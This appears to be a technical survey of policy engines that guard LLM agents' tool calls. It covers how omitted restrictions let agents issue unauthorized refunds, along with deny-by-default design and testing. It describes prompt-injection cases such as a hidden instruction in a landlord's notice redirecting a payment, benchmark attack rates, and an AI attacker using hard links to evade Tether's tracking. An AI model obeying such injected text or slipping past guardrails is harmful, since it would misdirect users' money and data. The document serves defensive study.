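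A protected field also needs something trusted to authorize its value. A customer's email may contain an account number, but the email can't authorize a payment to that account. Trusted code can check the number against the shop's approved accounts and then release it for use in the `recipient` field only. That release can't authorize the amount or the choice of tool.

CXI still depends on the author choosing the right class. If somebody classifies `recipient` as opaque, an attacker's account number can pass through as ordinary text.

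This strictness can keep agents from completing tasks. In a test with 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized action, but the agents safely completed only 231 tasks. CXI could not parse the model's output in 73 cases, and in another 61 nothing authorized the effect of the proposed change. In the other 35, the agents made an authorized change but didn't solve the task. Some of the 61 refusals may have been correct, so incomplete authorization may have blocked fewer than 61 tasks that should have been allowed.

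Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, take a different approach, in which a permission names an effect and the resources it can affect. The shop's permission for refunds might be:

```text
payment.refund("acct-104", "acct-221") {
  args: [recipient, amount]
  where: { amount: range(0, 1000) }
}
```

A separate declaration connects the tool `issue_refund` to the effect `payment.refund(recipient)`, so Agenra compares the recipient in the call with the accounts in the permission. A permission must name at least one resource, so its author can't leave out the accounts. Agenra rejects a call with no recipient because there is no resource to compare. It also rejects any argument that the tool's declaration doesn't list, and any call that matches no permission.

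Omitting an optional part of the permission has a different effect depending on the part. Without the `where` line, the agent can refund any amount. Without a quota, which limits how often the agent can use the permission during a task, Agenra assumes a quota of one. An author who wants no limit has to write `unlimited`. The permission above therefore allows a single refund, and even a failed refund uses up the quota.

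The check on recipients also relies on an accurate tool declaration. If the declaration gave the effect a fixed resource, such as the name of the shop, Agenra would check that name and ignore the account in the call. Shivakumar and colleagues tested a similar mistake by declaring too few effects for a tool that deletes several objects at once, and Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion.

### Defaults that allow the call or pass it on

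*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) defines a grammar in which every policy ends with `default allow` or `default deny`, so a file without that line isn't a valid policy. However, both the paper's sample policy and the one used in its experiments use `default allow`.

That choice is less risky in Tether than it would be in Progent, because Tether's rules cover actions rather than named tools. Tether runs each of the agent's shell commands in a temporary copy of the file system and records what the command does. It reduces this record to 11 kinds of action, such as reading a file, copying one or uploading one to the internet, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows every action. An unfamiliar program still has to read files and use the network, so the rules about those actions apply to it. If a command omits an argument and the program fills in a default, Tether records the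 file or website the program actually used.

In one example, an agent copies a confidential inventory into a status report. No rule covers copying, so Tether allows it by default but marks the report as sensitive. A rule about uploads then blocks the agent from uploading the report. Without that rule, the default would have allowed the upload.

Even a policy with `default deny` can allow actions that it doesn't mention. A Tether policy can include another policy through a `grant` clause, which applies when no local rule matches. Tether then allows the action if either the first policy's own default or the granted policy allows it. If the granted policy has `default allow`, that default takes effect in the first policy too, so a reader has to check the last line of every granted policy. A `require` clause is safer, since it can only remove permission.

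In tests on recorded coding sessions, Tether blocked all 344 attacks it could model and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. These figures leave out sessions with actions that Tether can't yet track, such as database queries and background programs. Tether also isn't suited to the refund policy, because its rules can test which website a request goes to but not which account the money goes to.

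Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes an engine that doesn't have to settle every call with written rules. It has four stages:

1. Written rules allow or deny the clear cases, such as a change to a system file.
2. A search for known attack patterns and a trained classifier examine the call, and either can block it.
3. A separate language model reviews calls that the policy marks for review, or that the classifier finds suspicious but not clearly dangerous.
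4. A person decides the calls that are still in doubt. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, Parallax refuses the call.

Fokou calls the design fail-closed because an error at any stage blocks the action. But a call that no rule mentions isn't an error, so it appears to move on to the second stage, which looks for things like disguised commands and exposed passwords. A refund to `acct-950` contains neither, so it could get through unless a rule sends refunds for review. In its default configuration, Parallax blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks and raised no false alarms, but this doesn't show how it would treat an ordinary-looking refund that somebody forgot to restrict.

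The ai-tool-guard library allows a call by default when no rule matches, according to its documentation. If the shop added `cancel_order` without writing a rule for it, the agent could use the tool immediately.

### The refund policy in three languages

The table shows how Progent, Agenra and CXI treat the refund agent under their published rules. For CXI, leaving out a restriction means nothing trusted authorizes the value.

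| Situation | Progent | Agenra | CXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls `cancel_order`, which no rule mentions | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The policy lists two recipients, and the agent refunds `acct-950` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The policy doesn't restrict recipients, and the agent refunds `acct-950` | Allow | The policy is invalid | Refuse |
| The policy doesn't restrict amounts, and the agent refunds 900,000 dollars to `acct-104` | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
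| The policy lists two recipients, and the call has no recipient | Not specified | Refuse | Refuse |
| The policy doesn't limit the number of refunds, and the agent makes a second valid one | Allow | Refuse | Refuse unless separately authorized |

All three deny by default and agree on the first two situations, but they differ when a rule permits the tool and leaves something out. Someone comparing these products would learn much more by deleting one restriction at a time from a working policy than by testing an unlisted tool.

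### What a proof about the engine leaves out

The developers of Agenra and Tether used Lean to prove that parts of their engines work correctly. Such a proof can establish that the engine allows a call only if the policy allows it. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows and I is the set that the shop intends to allow, the shop also needs

A(P) ⊆ I

The proof can't establish this, because *I* doesn't appear in it. If the author forgets the limit on refund amounts, *A(P)* grows to include a refund of $900,000. The engine still follows the policy exactly, so every theorem about the engine remains true.

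Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule". In one of their experiments, for example, an agent has to send Alice a version of a private report that contains only its public fields. The original policy required the message to be classified as public, but did not require it to come from the program that prepares the public version. The agent could therefore send Alice unrelated public text.

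When the researchers replayed calls captured in earlier tests, the original policy admitted five that it should have refused. A simpler guard, handwritten for comparison, admitted none of them. After the researchers added the missing rule, Agenra refused all five and still accepted all six legitimate ways of delivering the report. The new rule checks which program produced the text but not what went into that program, so an attacker's text can still reach Alice if the agent runs it through the program first. A further rule closes this gap, but the proofs did not reveal that either rule was missing.

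Automated tests can find some omissions if someone describes the forbidden results separately from the policy. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 altered versions of their policies and checked whether each could lead to a forbidden result or prevent a useful one. Seven versions allowed forbidden results, and two of those also prevented useful ones. Another 22 only prevented useful results. Agenra rejected seven more as invalid, and the verdict on the remaining 31 didn't change. Some of those 31 alterations may have been harmless, but the check only tests whether at least one forbidden result and one useful result are possible, so it can miss a policy that has become weaker in some other way.

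Tether lets an author write down part of I and prove that the policy respects it. The author states a requirement that something must never happen. A language model then tries either to write a proof, which Lean checks, or to find a sequence of actions that breaks the requirement. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such requirements for the policy in their experiments, for action sequences of any length. If the policy had been missing a rule that one of these requirements depends on, the proof would have failed.

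The author can still forget a requirement, or forget to label the data it protects. One of the seven requirements is that secret data never reaches the agent, but this covers only data that somebody has labeled as secret. Tether gives unlabeled files a default label. If that default is "public" and the file with the shop's payment password is unlabeled, the agent can read the password even though the theorem holds.

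The proofs also start from the list of actions Tether recorded, so they can't account for any action it failed to notice. In a test with an AI attacker, an early version missed some ways of reaching a file, such as hard links, which give one file several names, and the attacker succeeded in 40% of its attempts. After two rounds of corrections, the attacker no longer succeeded.

### Policies written by language models

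Different tasks need different permissions, and few people would write a new policy for each one. Progent has a language model write the policy from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. The model writes the first version before the agent reads any outside data, so an attacker's email can't influence it.

The instructions tell the model to remove tools that are irrelevant to the task and to restrict the arguments of the remaining tools. If the model forgets to list a needed tool, the agent is denied that tool and may fail the task, but if it forgets to limit an argument, the agent is allowed to use any value.

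Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and ASB:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defense | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, with automatic updates to the policy | 1.0% |
| ASB, no defense | 70.3% |
| ASB, with Progent | 3.9% |

The Progent paper describes task success as maintained on both benchmarks and shows it in charts. The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 5% of the time with every model tested as the policy writer. A defense that removes irrelevant tools but ignores arguments stopped fewer attacks than Progent and let the agent complete fewer tasks, which suggests that restricting arguments accounts for much of Progent's advantage.

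The model can propose changes to the policy while the agent works. As in AWS's comparison of policy versions, a solver checks whether the new policy is more permissive than the old one. If it is, the change needs approval; if not, Progent applies it automatically. Only 6% of proposals on AgentDojo needed approval. Deleting the limit on recipients normally would, so the check can detect a restriction that the model drops later, but not one that was missing from the first policy, because there is no earlier policy to compare it with. In the main tests, Progent approved every change automatically to imitate a careless user.

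No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer would never let the agent send money without a restriction on who could receive it. This suggests that they expected models to omit the restriction sometimes, but they don't report how often the reviewer had to add one.

The attack figures don't show what a policy allows, because an attack can fail even when the policy would have allowed it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. The notice can contain a hidden instruction to use the same tool to redirect a different payment to the attacker. If the agent ignores the instruction, the test records a failed attack, whether or not the policy restricts the recipient.

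Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measure this hidden access directly. For each of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, they create calls that the task doesn't need and ask the defense whether it would allow them. These include calls to unnecessary tools, calls with the wrong arguments and calls that leave an argument out. Each has a weight w, from 1 for a reversible action such as reading a file to 27 for an irreversible one that affects money or other people. The score is

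leakage = (total w of the unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (total w of all unneeded calls)

Suppose there are three unneeded calls. One is a payment to an attacker, with a weight of 27. The other two are file reads with a weight of 1 each, one of the wrong file and one that names no file. A defense that allows only the payment scores 27/29, or about 0.93, while one that allows only the two reads scores 2/29, or about 0.07. The weights reflect the possible harm, but they also let a defense ignore missing arguments in low-risk calls and still get a good score.

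Sharma and colleagues tested five defenses, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a language model to review actions. The amount of unneeded access the defenses allowed, measured by a leakage score, varied widely, and neither attack success nor task success predicted it. Two defenses had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but the one with less leakage completed more tasks, by 37 percentage points. Stricter restrictions therefore don't necessarily reduce task success, although another defense achieved part of its low score by refusing calls it should have allowed for its tasks. The scores also changed when the researchers used a different model to make the decisions or repeated the same questions.

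A defense may allow an unneeded call because the policy's author left out a condition, because the policy language can't express one, or because a model judged the call harmless, so leakage isn't simply a count of forgotten restrictions.

A complete policy can still fail if a model applies it inconsistently. Sistla and colleagues gave auto mode the text of their own policy. It caught 89.2% of the attacks that Tether caught, and missed the rest partly because it sometimes allowed requests to websites that weren't on the allowlist. Tether's advantage may be smaller in practice, since a language model helped write the policy and the researchers refined it using sessions from the same benchmarks.

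None of these studies reports how often a model mistakenly leaves out a restriction when it writes a policy. AgentDojo has a reference solution for each task with the exact arguments it needs, so researchers could count the generated rules that leave one of those arguments unrestricted.

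## Ways to make omissions explicit in agent guardrails, and their costs

A forgotten restriction looks just like a deliberate omission, so designers can change the format to distinguish the two, or make the engine respond more safely when something is missing. The table lists seven ways to do this.

| Measure | Absence it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields with no default | A field missing from a rule | A field with too broad a value |
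| Words such as "all" and "none" instead of blanks | An empty or null value in a rule | An "all" that somebody wrote without thinking |
| Rejecting unknown fields | A field missing because of a misspelling | A field that nobody tried to write |
| Denying the call when a restriction can't be evaluated | Data missing from the call, or an evaluation error | A prohibition that is false, with no error, when data is missing |
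| Keeping the last policy that loaded | A missing or malformed policy | A new machine with no earlier policy |
| Displaying the effective policy | A missing policy, rule or field, if somebody looks | Data missing from a call |
| Deleting one field at a time in tests | Fields whose absence widens access | A restriction that the author never wrote |

Tools that no rule mentions still need a default denial.

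### Required fields and explicit words

Django, a framework for building websites, can generate a web form from a database table. A setting called `fields` lists the columns that users can edit. Originally, a form without this setting let users edit every column, including any that a developer added later, so adding an `is_admin` column could let users make themselves administrators. Django later replaced this default.

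Plant (2012) reports in *ModelForms and the Rails input handling vulnerability* that Django's core developers discussed the problem privately and couldn't agree on what to do. Plant favored the most secure option. Django 1.6 deprecated the old default, which included every column when a form didn't specify its fields, and the developers told users who wanted every column to write `"__all__"`. Version 1.8 made the omission an error. When this affected the code-review tool Review Board, its developers had trouble finding the new requirement in the documentation.

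Writing `"__all__"` exposes the same columns as the old default did, but people can search for it. Astral's *django-all-with-model-form (DJ007)* describes an automated check that flags every use. A developer can also avoid Django's error by supplying `exclude`, a denylist, instead of `fields`. Users can then edit any new column that nobody adds to the denylist.

An agent policy could likewise require `recipients` to be "all", "none" or a list with at least one entry. If a program then dropped an empty list while saving the policy, the engine would reject the file instead of allowing refunds to everyone. The main risk is that people will write "all" because it's the quickest way to clear the error. In the database experiment, many administrators granted every privilege when they didn't know which one was missing. The error message should therefore name the missing field and shouldn't offer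 "all" as the fix.

### Unknown fields and failed restrictions

An engine that rejects unknown fields will catch `recipient` written in place of `recipients`, as long as it checks every level of the file. OpenClaw's strict configuration design, published by Claw, rejects unknown fields at the top level and inside nested sections. An invalid file prevents the agent's gateway from starting, but diagnostic commands still work, so an administrator can find the mistake.

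This makes it harder to run different versions together. If the shop uses a new field before updating every machine, the older engines reject the whole policy. OpenClaw has a troubleshooting entry for a gateway that stops after an update because an older copy of the program is still installed. An older engine could safely ignore a new field that grants permission but not one that restricts it, and it can't distinguish the two unless the format marks them.

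The phrasing of a restriction also affects what happens when data is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, then checks tool calls against those rules without a model. A "precondition" rule blocks a call until a condition is true, and a "forbidden" rule blocks a call while a condition is true. If the engine can't determine whether the condition is true, a precondition rule blocks the call and a forbidden rule lets it through. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for requirements about confirmation and authorization. For the same reason, it is safer for the shop to permit refunds to active accounts than to prohibit refunds to frozen ones. If a policy already contains prohibitions, the engine can deny a call when one of them raises an error, as Redpanda does.

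### Keeping the last policy that loaded

If a new policy is malformed, an engine can keep using the previous one. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, calls this "fail stale" and now uses it where possible. Elsewhere, it has decided case by case whether to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced functionality is better than no service.

OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks* describes a similar method. A running gateway ignores an invalid edit and keeps its current configuration, but a gateway that is starting up rejects an invalid file, so a typo might cause no trouble until somebody restarts the gateway days later. A repair command can restore the last good copy.

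When OpenClaw itself changes the file, it compares the result with the last good copy and rejects changes that remove certain fields or make the file much smaller. This could stop a faulty program from deleting half the policy, but would probably miss the loss of one line, such as `recipients`.

Keeping an old policy can also preserve access that somebody has tried to remove. Suppose the shop takes `acct-221` off the list after a fraud, but the new file contains a stray comma. The engine keeps the old policy and still allows refunds to `acct-221`. The engine should at least alert somebody and show which version is in force. The shop could also set a time limit after which the engine refuses refunds. This would eventually stop the payments but could interrupt legitimate work.

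### Comparing decisions before and after a change

A display of the effective policy shows which settings apply, but a reader still has to work out their consequences. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) describes ACtests, a tool that compares what a website allows before and after a configuration change. ACtests runs a test copy of the application with the old and new configurations, without changing live data. It sends the same requests under each configuration and lists those with different results.

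The researchers used ACtests to compare 193 publicly shared versions of five web applications with the official versions. They found 168 vulnerabilities in 72 of the shared versions. In one package with more than 10 million downloads, a rule blocked three sensitive folders but left out a fourth. The researchers reported 135 of the vulnerabilities. Maintainers confirmed 54 and had fixed 44 by publication, but rejected eight others, in some cases because the exposed data was already public.

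ACtests flagged 874 risky changes, or about 4.5 per package, so most of them were not on the list of vulnerabilities. An administrator could review that many for one configuration change, but the work would add up if the configuration changed every day.

How much a test reveals depends heavily on which requests it tries. When Xiang and colleagues changed the access rules of five deployed systems, trying every combination of user, resource and action revealed all the effects, while replaying old logs revealed between 0% and 80%. The 0% came from a company whose log covered only 1.4 days. But replaying even a year of the shop's refunds wouldn't reveal that somebody had deleted the recipient list if every refund had gone to an approved account. Trying every combination took less than ten minutes for four of the systems and 1.2 hours for part of Wikipedia.

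### Deleting one field at a time

A field-deletion test starts with a working policy, removes one part, and checks whether the agent can do anything new. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows, and P − f the policy without part f. The engine passes if, for every f, it either rejects P − f or satisfies

A(P − f) ⊆ A(P)

Suppose the shop's engine requires `tool` and `effect` in every rule, denies calls if `default` is missing, and treats a missing `max_amount` or `recipients` as no limit. Each test starts from the original refund policy, with no earlier policy to fall back on.

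| Deleted part | Test call | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `default: deny` | Cancel an order | Refuse | Refuse |
| The `lookup_order` rule | Look up an order | Allow | Refuse |
| The `issue_refund` rule | Refund 900 dollars to `acct-104` | Allow | Refuse |
| `tool` or `effect` in either rule | Look up an order | Allow | Refuse, because the policy doesn't load |
| `acct-221` in the list | Refund 900 dollars to `acct-221` | Allow | Refuse |
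| `max_amount` | Refund 900,000 dollars to `acct-104` | Refuse | **Allow** |
| `recipients` | Refund 900 dollars to `acct-950` | Refuse | **Allow** |

Deleting `max_amount` or `recipients` allows calls that the deleted field would have blocked. To detect this, each test call has to break only one restriction. A refund of 900,000 dollars to `acct-950` breaks both, so the engine would still refuse it if either field were deleted, and the test would miss the deletion.

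The shop should also replace each value with `[]` and with null, and try calls that leave out an argument. It should test legitimate calls too, because an engine that refuses everything passes the deletion test. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) recommends choosing a set of lawful requests in advance, such as routine refunds, and checking that the guardrail still allows every one after a change, even if the change improves something else.

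The rewritten policy has an entry for every argument of each tool, assuming that `lookup_order` takes an order number and `issue_refund` takes an amount and a recipient:

```yaml
default: deny
rules:
  - tool: lookup_order
    effect: allow
    arguments:
      order_id: all
  - tool: issue_refund
    effect: allow
    arguments:
      amount: {max: 1000}
      recipient: [acct-104, acct-221]
```

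The engine must also require every field and compare each rule with the tool's schema. It rejects the policy if an argument has no entry, if an entry names an argument that the tool doesn't have, or if a value is empty or null. If a call leaves out an argument, the engine refuses the call unless the rule sets that argument to `all`. To suspend refunds, an administrator writes `recipient: none`.

With these rules, deleting the amount limit or the recipient list makes the policy invalid, and no other single deletion widens access. Requiring an entry for each argument would also have revealed that a policy in the *Sapien* evaluation left a payment's new recipient unconstrained. An administrator can still change the limit to 100,000 dollars or write `recipient: all`, but a reviewer can see the change in the file and question it.

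A policy with a separate prohibition fails the deletion test if it remains valid without the prohibition, because the calls that the prohibition blocked would then go through. The shop can rewrite some prohibitions as limits on grants. For the rest, it can compare each new version of the policy with the old one and require approval for any increase in access, as Progent does.

These tests examine a policy before anyone deploys it, so they can't detect a gateway that never received the policy. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) suggests sending an engine requests that it should refuse or escalate. If the engine approves all of them, the policy no longer enforces anything. The shop could test each new gateway with a simulated refund to `acct-950`.

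### How well automated checks find dangerous faults

Deliberately inserted faults can also show how well a checking program works. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TEXT2NGAC*, use language models to turn written policies into a graph of permissions, and then use a separate program to check the graph. The checker detected 915 of 918 inserted faults, or 99.7%, but the researchers had designed those faults around its checks. They therefore added 420 more, based on mistakes that the language models had actually made, and grouped the faults by their effect:

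| Effect of the fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| Opens access through a structural fault, such as a permission with no basis in the text | 438 of 438 (100%) |
| Opens access in a plausible way, such as a permission that covers too much | 69 of 183 (37.7%) |
| Closes access | 593 of 597 (99.3%) |

The table leaves out harmless duplicates. Across its first two rows, the checker found about 82% of the faults that opened access. That figure depends on how many faults of each kind the researchers inserted, but the checker was clearly weakest on a type of fault that users are unlikely to report.

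Most of the misses involved permissions that were too broad. For example, a permission meant for a patient's ID number might cover the whole record, including the password and security question. The checker caught only 11 of 120 such faults, because the broader permission is valid and comes from a real sentence in the policy. A simple additional check, which compared each permission with its source sentence, found 114 of the 120 but also flagged between 2.3% and 5.3% of the correct permissions for review.

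In the experiment, an early version of the checker missed every permission that the researchers had invented. They fixed this by requiring each permission to list its source sentences, and the checker then found all the invented ones. This is direct evidence that required fields help, although this field records where a permission came from rather than what it allows.

None of the 12 fault types deletes a prohibition, so the results don't show how often the checker would detect a missing one. The closest test emptied the response part of rules that trigger an automatic action, and the checker detected every case.

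Yu and colleagues measured how often rules written by a language model have structural faults. NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. In one case, the model turned "authenticate the user" into a rule that blocked all tools until the user had signed in. Those included the two tools needed to sign in, so the agent could never have started work.

NOMOS often repairs a faulty rule by dropping it or applying it to fewer tools. Since its rules only block calls, these repairs can only widen access. NOMOS records each repair in a report, but somebody needs to read it.

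NOMOS reduced violations of a separate, handwritten set of rules from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's changes and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the shop agent's. Of the 43 violations that remained after the structural checks, 42 occurred because the generated rules left out a requirement or didn't apply it to the right tool.

### What stricter policies cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with three attempts at each task under each of three policies. One policy had no restrictions and another removed administrator rights. The strictest also limited internet access and made most of the file system read-only. Before each run, they checked that every restriction was active and discarded the test machine if any was not.

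Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without administrator rights and to 65.1% with all the restrictions. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the extra failures came from them running out of time or producing a wrong solution. On two tasks that the researchers studied more closely, the typical cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a workaround.

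Administrators can predict much of this loss. The benchmark has a reference solution for each task, and 50 of these solutions still worked under the strictest policy. The success rate hardly changed on those 50 tasks, but it fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a different solution. The shop could similarly run its routine jobs under a new policy before deploying it and add any missing permissions.

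The agents in this study received no explanation of the policy and discovered each restriction only when an operation failed. NOMOS returns the rule that blocked a call to the agent. With it, the airline agent's success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% and the shop agent's fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, both within the margin of error. Clearer refusals may have helped the agents in this study, but the NOMOS tasks were too different from coding to be sure.

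Fixing a rule that never takes effect can make an agent fail at ordinary tasks. In tests with the messaging service Slack, one NOMOS rule depended on an argument that the tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. An automated check replaced it with a broader rule covering any destination the user hadn't named. Attacks that led to a harmful call fell from 15 in 105 to none, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks required the agent to use names or addresses it had found in messages, and the broader rule blocked these too.

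Neither study separately measures the burden of making authors fill in every field. A policy can require an entry for each argument and still have `all` for most of them, which adds work for the author without blocking any calls.

### Lockouts, failed upgrades and disabled guardrails

Two outages are the strongest evidence against strict handling of missing fields. One occurred on June 12, 2025, when Google added a policy with blank fields to its system for managing customers' usage limits. According to Google's incident report, reproduced by Ventrata, the data reached every region within seconds and crashed the program that read it. The outage affected OpenAI, Shopify and many other companies, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

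Cloudflare had a similar failure on December 5, 2025. After a configuration change, its firewall code tried to read a missing value and returned errors instead of web pages. The failure affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

Both companies' programs failed because they couldn't handle a missing value; neither company had deliberately chosen to refuse requests when a field was missing. Google would have prevented its outage by rejecting the blank fields before the policy left the editing system, so a strict check can reduce the risk of a lockout if it runs early enough. The check is more dangerous if thousands of machines first apply it when they load a new policy. Companies can reduce that risk by testing the new policy on a few machines while the rest keep the previous version.

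New required fields cause similar trouble during upgrades. If the refund tool gains a `currency` argument, the rewritten policy becomes invalid until somebody adds an entry for it. Django gave developers two versions' notice of its new requirement, and an agent platform could do the same with a warning that lists every affected policy. In the meantime, the old policy could stay in force and the engine could refuse only calls that use the new argument.

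People may also respond to a strict guardrail by turning it off, as they may respond to approval fatigue by accepting every prompt. Suppose a strict guardrail blocks a fraction s of harmful calls and a lenient one blocks l, and a share q of users switch off only the strict one. If all users face similar risks, the strict guardrail prevents more harm only if

(1 − q)s > l

For example, if s is 98% and l is 90%, the advantage disappears once about 8% of users switch the strict guardrail off. *Permission Denied* and *NOMOS* can't provide a realistic value for q because their agents couldn't disable the restrictions. A product can keep q lower by letting an administrator relax one field for an hour instead of disabling the whole policy.

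### When it is reasonable to allow a call after a failure

Whether to allow a call that the engine can't check depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the call is harmful, H the harm if it goes ahead, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate call. Allowing it is cheaper on average if

pH < (1 − p)C

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop 900 dollars and delaying a legitimate one costs 20 dollars. Allowing unchecked refunds makes sense only if p, the probability that a refund is wrong, is below 20/920, or about 2%.

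The value of p depends on why the check failed. As with hidden attributes, the usual fraud rate is a poor guide to p if an attacker may have caused the agent to omit the recipient. Failing open is therefore hard to justify for any failure an attacker can cause.

Failing open is easier to justify for usage limits. After its outage, Google promised to make its checks fail open, and letting some customers exceed their limits for an hour does less harm than refusing everybody. Commands that diagnose or repair the guardrail should also keep working. Anthropic lets version limits fail open for a similar reason. The engine should also allow reads of public information, such as the shop's opening hours, and emergency actions that reduce danger, such as stopping a robot. It should record each call that it allows this way, because a broken check could otherwise go unnoticed for months.

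Looking up an order changes nothing, but it can reveal a customer's address, so the engine should use the last good policy and refuse the lookup if there isn't one. Refunds, deletions and messages that send customer data outside the shop are hard to undo, so the engine should refuse them or hold them for a person to check.
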